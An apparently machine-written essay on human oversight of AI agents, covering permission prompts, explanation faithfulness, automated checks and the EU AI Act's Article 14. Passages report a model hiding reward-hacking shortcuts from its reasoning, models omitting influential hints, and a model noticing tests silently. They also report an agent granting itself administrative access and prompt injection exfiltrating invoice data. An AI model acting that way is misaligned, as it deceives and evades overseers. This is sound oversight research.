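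People can overlook evidence even after producing it themselves. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code passed the checks provided. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. The table covers the 71 tasks with silent faults.

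| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, bringing the total to 28. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the billing fault. In 79% of the tasks where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

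People seemed more attentive after the code visibly failed, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people.

### One dangerous command

A permission prompt requires the much smaller judgement of whether one action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how well people make that judgement. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect.

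The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check, in which a separate model decides whether each action is safe enough to proceed, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where their review would have been most useful.

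Detection also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. This looks like the effect seen in baggage screening, where people miss more targets when targets are rare, since each tester saw dozens of harmless commands and a single dangerous one. But people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so the drop could partly reflect who reached the later prompts rather than a change in anyone's behavior.

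The experiment provides little evidence about explanations because it did not vary the prompt's content. A plain sentence about the command's effect might have raised detection to 50%, or people might have stopped reading that sentence too.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so the potential loss in the inequality for checking was small. A developer whose own files were at risk might check more often. She might also check less often, because she could be in more of a hurry and nobody would be evaluating her. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain guide to ordinary work, although it would need a very large correction to indicate good supervision.

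Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. If they refused 3% of safe commands, their d′ would be about 0.8, falling to about 0.2 after 50 prompts. The students in the vehicle experiment had a d′ of 1.8 with the basic display. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. This comparison alone is not enough to decide whether such checks should replace people's approvals.

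### Plans and prompts in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that in everyday work, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission.

The two rates do not measure how many errors people catch, so they don't establish that people read plans and don't read prompts, though that may be true. A user may reject a good plan because seeing it has changed her mind about what she wants. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them. The rates do show that users often treat a plan as open to discussion and a permission request as an obstacle.

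*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and side-by-side views of file changes as the most informative things users approve. The most common prompt, a raw command on one line, is among the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the file contains. That study found that the user's review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents damaged files. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

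People who check an agent's results carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

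People who approve prompts without reviewing them do not necessarily trust the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Some experienced users seem to supervise differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They have moved from approving actions ("in the loop") to monitoring them ("on the loop"). This works only if they are watching, which is harder for a developer running several agents at once.

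### Changing what the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that, unlike Anthropic's, varied the content of the approval prompt. It studies actions that look harmless on their own. In the main example, a user tells an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

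The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary. As with the tug and the barge, the danger comes from the connection between two things that each look normal.

Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four versions of the prompt, made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. The first version briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also gave the user's original instructions and a full log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and briefly stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not call the action a violation. The table includes sensitivity and bias, calculated from the pooled decisions.

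| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | c | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33 seconds | 43 |

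More information helped people refuse unsafe requests. They became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and less inclined to accept requests overall, whereas fuller displays in the vehicle experiments made people more inclined to accept. One likely reason is that the last two prompts repeated what the user had forbidden, so people could check the action against an independent standard instead of the agent's reasons for it. Another is that half the requests were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious.

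The benefit of adding a statement of the consequence to the log is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the statement and seven of 30 without it.

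The best prompt also added 17 seconds to the median decision compared with the short description, which would come to about 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. Workload rose by more than half. A developer who faces one dangerous command in several hundred might soon stop reading the statement of consequences, but this experiment did not test that.

The study also gave participants only correct statements. In the proposed system, a monitor would generate these statements from a record of what the agent did, without using the agent's own account. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and flagged the other six as having too little evidence to judge. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice an incorrect statement.

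## Whether an explanation reports what the system actually did

The line of text about vessel B helps the ferry operator only if the navigation software really treated the barge as separate traffic. The fourth premise in the case for explanation is that explanations accurately report what the system did. Whether they do depends mostly on how the software produces them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

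An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the system's action and *plausible* if it convinces its reader. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that what the explanation says about the world is true.

The explanation "Vessel B is separate traffic" is false, but it is faithful if the software relied on it, and it can help the operator find the mistake. "The turn keeps the ferry 140 metres from the nearest vessel" may be true and convincing, yet unfaithful if distance played no part in the choice. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, similarly allows flawed reasoning to count as faithful if it is genuine.

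A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but to judge faithfulness, someone has to know how the system works or change one of the stated reasons and see whether the action changes. Users' ratings of explanations, such as those the four marine officers gave, are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Three sources of explanation

A planner that chooses between routes by scoring them can explain its choice with the same scores, so the explanation matches how it chose. The explanation may still be incomplete, as when the contrastive explanation of the ferry's turn left out the towline.

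Engineers can explain a neural network that steers from camera images by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour afterwards. They vary the input many times, record what the network does, and look for a simple rule that gives nearly the same answers. Suppose the rule "turn if another vessel will pass within 200 metres" matches the network in 96 of 100 test scenes. In the other four, the rule explains a decision that the network did not make, and those may well be the unusual scenes, such as one vessel towing another.

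The rule can also match the network's decisions without describing how the network makes them. Nearby vessels usually look large on camera, so the network might be responding to apparent size rather than distance. The rule and the network would then disagree only when a small vessel came close or a huge one passed far away.

Language models can explain themselves in words, either after acting or in a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model processes it when generating what comes next. But much of the computation happens in internal numbers that never become text, and a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible reason for almost any action.

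### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers can test whether an explanation omits a cause by introducing one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

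Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a crucial step, the model probably did not depend on that step. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test in which researchers change a factor that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. For the ferry, they could move the tug to the other side and see whether the software still proposed the same turn.

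The results vary a good deal. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other language models, although that study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. When a model doesn't mention a hint, the rest of its reasoning can still be true. For a supervisor, however, the omission may be the most important part, because she cannot question a reason she never sees.

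Training can make omissions more common. Companies train models on tasks that a program grades, and a model can sometimes earn a good grade by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test cases without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

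Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts.

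This was one small run, and it did not produce a production model. But in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode to show why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Even after the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, far more often than the models in the hint study mentioned their hints. This may be because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, while a shortcut in a program may take several steps to work out. If so, written reasoning is more informative about actions that require planning than about small influences on a judgement.

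That advantage may shrink as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What incorrect explanations do to decisions

An experiment with 136 people suggests that the effect of a bad explanation depends partly on what its reader already knows. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) used a short test to sort participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts, then asked them to identify 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again.

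The AI misidentified half of the birds. Half of its explanations were incorrect, both for its right answers and for its wrong ones. Some participants read a description of the bird's features, which counted as incorrect if it did not fit the species the AI had named. Others saw three similar photographs, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one named.

The table gives the non-experts' final accuracy, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

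| Type of explanation | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82 of 168 (49%) | 72 of 168 (43%) |
| Photographs | 74 of 150 (49%) | 55 of 150 (37%) |

Non-experts did worse with incorrect explanations, especially when the explanations were photographs. Across all participants, however, the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on final accuracy, though it did affect reliance on the AI. Correct explanations made participants more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and incorrect explanations made them more likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

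The experts' results show how a correct explanation can mislead. When the AI was wrong, experts with incorrect photographs rightly kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for experts with correct photographs. The three correct photographs all showed the species the AI had wrongly named, which reinforced the mistake, while incorrect ones could reveal it. In one case, the AI identified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The text explanations did not produce this pattern.

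"Incorrect" here meant that an explanation did not fit the AI's answer, which is different from being unfaithful, or misreporting how the AI reached that answer. The Tennessee warblers may have accurately reflected what the AI treated as similar. The experiment therefore directly tests how people respond to explanations that fit badly, but gives only indirect evidence about unfaithful explanations that fit well. The experts' mistakes suggest that an explanation that fits well can be more dangerous than one that fits badly.

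Incorrect explanations can also do harm after a person stops using the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations of correct advice made people perform worse both with the AI's help and later, when they worked alone. A ferry operator who reads invented reasons every day might learn the wrong rules for when to distrust the software.

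Researchers know less about how inaccurate an explanation has to be before it causes harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not shown how people's understanding changes as explanations become less correct.

### Reading time and misplaced confidence

An unfaithful explanation takes as long to read as a faithful one. If the operator spends 15 seconds reading that the turn keeps a safe distance and 20 seconds confirming the distance on the radar, she has spent 35 seconds on a reason that did not produce the turn, when she might have been looking at the tug.

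The explanation can also make the supervisor too confident. If 95% of the software's proposals are right, a faithful explanation will sometimes expose one of the 5% that are wrong, but an explanation written to fit whatever the software proposes almost never will.

| | Faithful explanation | Explanation written to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sound when the proposal is right | 98% | 98% |
| Looks sound when the proposal is wrong | 40% | 98% |
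| Chance of error if the explanation looks sound | 2.1% | 5% |

If the operator mistakes an explanation written to fit the system's output for a faithful one, she will think the chance of error is 2.1% when it is still 5%. If an error means ten minutes of extra work, she will expect to lose about 13 seconds on average by not checking, when the correct figure is 30. She will therefore skip a further 20-second check that would be worth making. Something similar may have happened to users of the condensed agent trace, who were as confident about the errors they missed as about the answers they rightly accepted.

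### Explanations tied to the execution record

One way to keep an explanation honest is to require evidence for each claim. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a program in September that does this for software agents. It first divides the user's request into separate requirements, such as finding the price of a child's ticket. At each step of the trace, a language model proposes answers to three questions about every requirement:

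- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does the agent's own text contain support for it?
- Does anything returned by a tool, such as a web page, contain support for it?

A "yes" counts only if it cites a specific entry in the trace, and fixed rules discard claims without valid support. The program then labels each combination of answers. If the agent treats a requirement as settled without any support, the label is "ungrounded". If a tool has returned the answer but the agent carries on as though it had not, the label is "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model writes a short account based on this report alone.

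The researchers compared the reports with ones people had built by hand for 32 traces. The program's reports matched 82% of the entries, while those from a language model that filled in the same form in one attempt matched 6%. The 6% is partly due to strict scoring, which counted an entry as wrong if it contained any mistake.

When a language model explained the trace directly, without a report, human evaluators judged 46% of its explanations unfaithful, though they rated 73% positively for completeness. In a comparison of overall quality, an automated judge rated 83% of the direct explanations positively, while people did so for only 22%. A company that used such a judge to test its explanations might end up selecting for plausibility.

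The method might have helped with some of the failed agent runs in the previous section, where the trace contained evidence that the agents ignored. It is less certain that it would expose the estimated ticket price in the aquarium task, because the agent's own text could count as support and the label might be "self grounded". The program treats that label as consistent with the evidence, although a careful reader could still see that no web page supported the price.

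"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here, because the program compares an explanation with the trace, not with the computation that chose each action. If the agent relied on a hint without mentioning it, an explanation with a reference for every sentence would omit the hint too. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only what the log records. They tested it on question-answering tasks and did not measure whether it helped supervisors catch errors.

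### Translating a model's internal activity

To find reasons that never reach the log, researchers have to examine the model itself. While a language model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate them. One copy, V, turns an activation *h* into a written description V(*h*). The other, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between

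*h* and R(V(*h*))

A description that omits important information makes the numbers harder to recover, so training favours informative text. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers supported such findings with other methods.

But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that helps R recover the numbers but misleads a human reader. The translator is also a language model and may add plausible details of its own. Even an accurate description shows only that information was present at one point in the computation, not that it caused the action.

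Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are currently more useful to investigators, who can spend days testing a translation against other evidence, than to a supervisor who must decide quickly on a proposal.

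## When to explain, and when to ask less of the supervisor

A faithful explanation can still come too late, or appear beside a proposal that the supervisor has already decided to approve. Researchers and companies have responded to such problems in two ways. One is to change when the explanation appears, how much it contains, or what the supervisor must do before seeing it. The other is to give her fewer decisions to make.

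### Before the action or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, and on each of four short drives it did three unexpected things, such as changing lanes to avoid a stopped truck. On one drive it explained nothing. On another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on a third it did so within a second afterwards. On the fourth it gave its reason and asked for permission.

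People rated their trust significantly higher on the drive where the car explained its actions beforehand than on any of the other three drives. Explaining afterwards brought no such gain. This may be why earlier driving studies disagreed, since the car explained before acting in the studies that found a benefit and afterwards in one that found none.

Workload did not differ significantly between the drives (p = .09), but it averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so an explanation could not have reduced it much. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either. People thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained itself and then acted.

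The experiment measured attitudes towards a car that always behaved sensibly, so extra trust did no harm. A ferry operator who trusts the software more because it explains its actions beforehand may be more willing to approve the turn across the towline. Each drive also had different events, which could account for some of the differences. A stronger reason to explain first is that a supervisor can only stop an action that has not happened yet.

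### On request, or only in difficult cases

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing pilots explanations only when they ask for them. This saves a supervisor reading time, but she has to recognise when she needs an explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between displays in two versions of the vehicle task. People asked for the fuller display more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the amount at risk did not affect their choice.

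People who could choose their display were no more accurate than people given a fixed one. In these two experiments, however, the fuller display did not improve accuracy even when people always had it, so there was little benefit for a free choice to preserve.

The finding about risk is more troubling for the ferry, because passing behind a tug looks easy. An operator who asks for details only when a decision feels hard would not ask for them here. Software that explains its decisions only in complex traffic might also give no explanation, because it detects two ordinary vessels. A better rule might be to show the full explanation whenever a mistake could cause a collision, however simple the manoeuvre looks.

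Another idea is to warn people when they trust the machine too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a similar vehicle experiment, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy, although the fuller display did, possibly because telling people to check does not make checking easier.

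### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that designers wrongly expect people to analyse every explanation. Thinking takes effort, so people instead form a general impression of how competent the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Their remedy comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement.

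In the study, 199 people recruited online were asked to make meals healthier. For each photograph of a meal, they chose an ingredient to remove and another to replace it. The correct one to remove was the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, with explanations, and was right about 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the most important ingredient. Participants could discover this by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of recognised ingredients.

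Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These three designs were meant to make them think. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Designs that forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
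| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think substantially reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people using these designs chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. For a ferry company, that could be a worthwhile trade-off, because refusing a sound manoeuvre usually does less harm than approving a dangerous one.

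The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Putting the explanation behind a button may therefore do more than save reading time, but the study cannot separate the effect of asking for an explanation from the effect of asking for the advice.

People found these designs more complex to use but did not find the task harder. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got both ingredients right 11% of the time with these designs, up from 2% with the simple explanations. For other people, the figure rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved at choosing which ingredient to remove.

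Even an extra half-minute per interaction lengthens the queue of ferries waiting for attention. Asking the operator to choose her own manoeuvre before seeing the software's would make her look closely at the tug, but would use much of the time the software was meant to save. Such designs are easier to justify for a few dangerous decisions than for every course change.

### Fewer decisions

The second response assumes that no display will make people examine hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic argues that permission prompts make users carry too much of the burden of security, often in the middle of other work. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check may be no check.

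The three main ways to reduce the number of decisions are to have a person approve a plan instead of each step, set limits in advance, or let an automated check pass routine actions. The ferry operator might approve a route before departure, but that route would not account for the tug. She might also require the software to get her approval before passing within 500 metres behind any tug. That rule would stop the dangerous turn even though the software has not recognised the tow, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

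Claude Code's "auto mode" combines limits with automated checks. The checking model tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Even at the user's request, the check should never allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

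In a case Anthropic describes, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it. A tired employee could easily have approved the request, because creating a role was part of the job.

An automated check could also make it easier for the supervisor to take the remaining decisions seriously. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check flags 0.5% of safe commands and 89% of dangerous ones (the rate in Anthropic's test with paid testers). The table compares two ways of using a supervisor over 10,000 commands.

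| | She reviews everything | She reviews flagged commands |
|---|---|---|
| Commands she sees | 10,000 | 59 |
| Dangerous commands among them | 10 | 9 |
| Dangerous commands that run without her seeing them | 0 | 1 |

About one in seven of the flagged commands is dangerous, so she has more reason to examine each one. If she refuses two of those nine, she does better than someone who reviews everything and catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, or about 1.4 of the ten. But this comparison depends on the invented false-alarm rate. If the check flagged 10% of safe commands, she would have about 1,000 to review, and very few of them would be dangerous.

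Some experts who have tried checking everything also dislike it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of specialists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers. Participants often checked every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's likely mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded these experiences but did not establish which approach found the most errors.

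### Errors that agents correct themselves

A supervisor who intervenes at every mistake may interrupt an agent that is about to correct it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how often this happens. In one of their examples, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the airline's website to continue the search.

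The October study covers 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 659 (55%) | 66 (33%) |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

When agents recovered from an error on desktop tasks, about half the time they did so within two steps. Waiting two steps before alerting anyone would avoid more than a quarter of the interruptions. The wait is sensible when an agent has opened the wrong page, but unsafe when it has run a command that deletes files, because the damage may happen before the agent notices.

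Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. A user who sees an agent fix two mistakes can't assume it will fix the third. Easier tasks may explain part of this pattern, since agents would both recover and succeed more often on them.

Duan and colleagues also built a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the agent, it identified between 59% and 75% of the lasting errors, and about 70% of its warnings were right. A supervisor who waited for its warnings would therefore miss 25–41% of the lasting errors. In practice she would miss more, because the researchers gave the program the time of each error, whereas a real monitor would have to detect the error first.

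The desktop agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models have overtaken all three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so current agents may need less help. The researchers did not intervene in any run, so the study does not show whether a person would have improved the result.

### Harm in real sessions

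Anthropic has also compared manual approval with automated checks in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

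Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 2% of manual sessions and 5% of automated ones. In 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 200 and 500, which at the published rates would contain about 13 and 12 harmful sessions. The overall risk would be nearly the same. If the systems flagged the same share of both kinds, automated sessions would be less than half as risky, but Anthropic did not publish the shares.

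The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users chose how to work, so those who relied on automated checks may have had different tasks or more experience. Still, the result is in the same direction as that of the controlled test, and it comes from real projects, where users had a stake in the outcome.

For high-stakes changes to the systems a company runs on, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves rather than rely on the check alone.

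### Mistakes by the checker, and loss of practice

The automated check can be wrong too. It allowed dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it. Apollo chose these attacks to be difficult, so the check may miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

In a 2026 post on his weblog, developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, and the program that downloads them might steal data. Each command would look routine. Willison therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limit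 doesn't depend on a person or machine recognising the attack, but it also makes the agent less useful.

The other objection, from Bainbridge, is that people who rarely make decisions lose their skill and their grasp of the situation. An operator who is told only about the turns the software cannot handle may not know what the other vessels have been doing, and catching up on that in two minutes is harder than learning the software's reasons.

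A possible compromise is to hand some work back to the person from time to time. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of automation that shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, this kind of automation lowered workload by about half a standard deviation. Measures of safety, such as noticing critical events, improved by about 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55).

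None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual work after a session with automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline. The ferry company could have operators steer by hand on quiet crossings, but these studies don't show how often they would need to.

### What oversight needs besides understanding

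With either response, an operator may understand the situation and still be unable to prevent an accident. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and lists four conditions that a person must meet to achieve it.

| Condition | What it requires | How the ferry operator could lack it |
|---|---|---|
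| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Her command reaches the ferry too late |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | She does not know about the towline |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | Her mind has wandered after hours of monitoring |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on punctual crossings |

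An explanation mainly helps the operator meet the second condition. Suppose that, when a dangerous proposal appears, she has independent chances of 95%, 80%, 70% and 95% of meeting the four conditions. She would then meet all four about 51% of the time. A perfect explanation would raise the second figure to 100% but the total only to 63%, because she would still be inattentive in three cases out of ten.

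The conditions are matters of degree, and the task determines how much of each is enough. A factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button, while a university employee overseeing software that ranks applicants may need only the power to disregard its ranking.

The framework also shows why some obvious remedies can backfire. Requiring people to justify their decisions may encourage them to pay attention, but if an operator has to write a report only when she overrides the software, she may approve a turn she doubts because she cannot yet explain what is wrong with it. A tool that selects cases for review can give her more time to understand each one, but she has no chance to understand the cases it leaves out.

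### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has a similar list. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
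- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a stop.

Explanations could help with the first and third items. The last two concern causal power, and Sterz and colleagues also connect them with self-control. They say little about the overseer's intentions and do not mention understanding the system's *inputs*. On the ferry, these inputs could be the radar tracks that the software read as two separate vessels.

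Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for mixing very specific demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones. Awareness of over-reliance is an odd legal requirement, since people can know about the tendency and still over-rely. The message in the trust-feedback experiment drew attention to misplaced trust but did not make anyone more accurate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and postponed Sections 1–3 of its third chapter (the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Article 14 is in Section 2 (European Commission, *Article 14*). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

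The delay arose partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Companies therefore still have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight of a particular system.

### Who feels responsible

Tools that help an overseer choose correctly can also make her feel less responsible for the choice. In Faas, Uth and colleagues' *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each of ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had disabled the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions.

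In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always available, and participants with one option made faster and more accurate decisions than the others. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. But they did not hold the developer more responsible.

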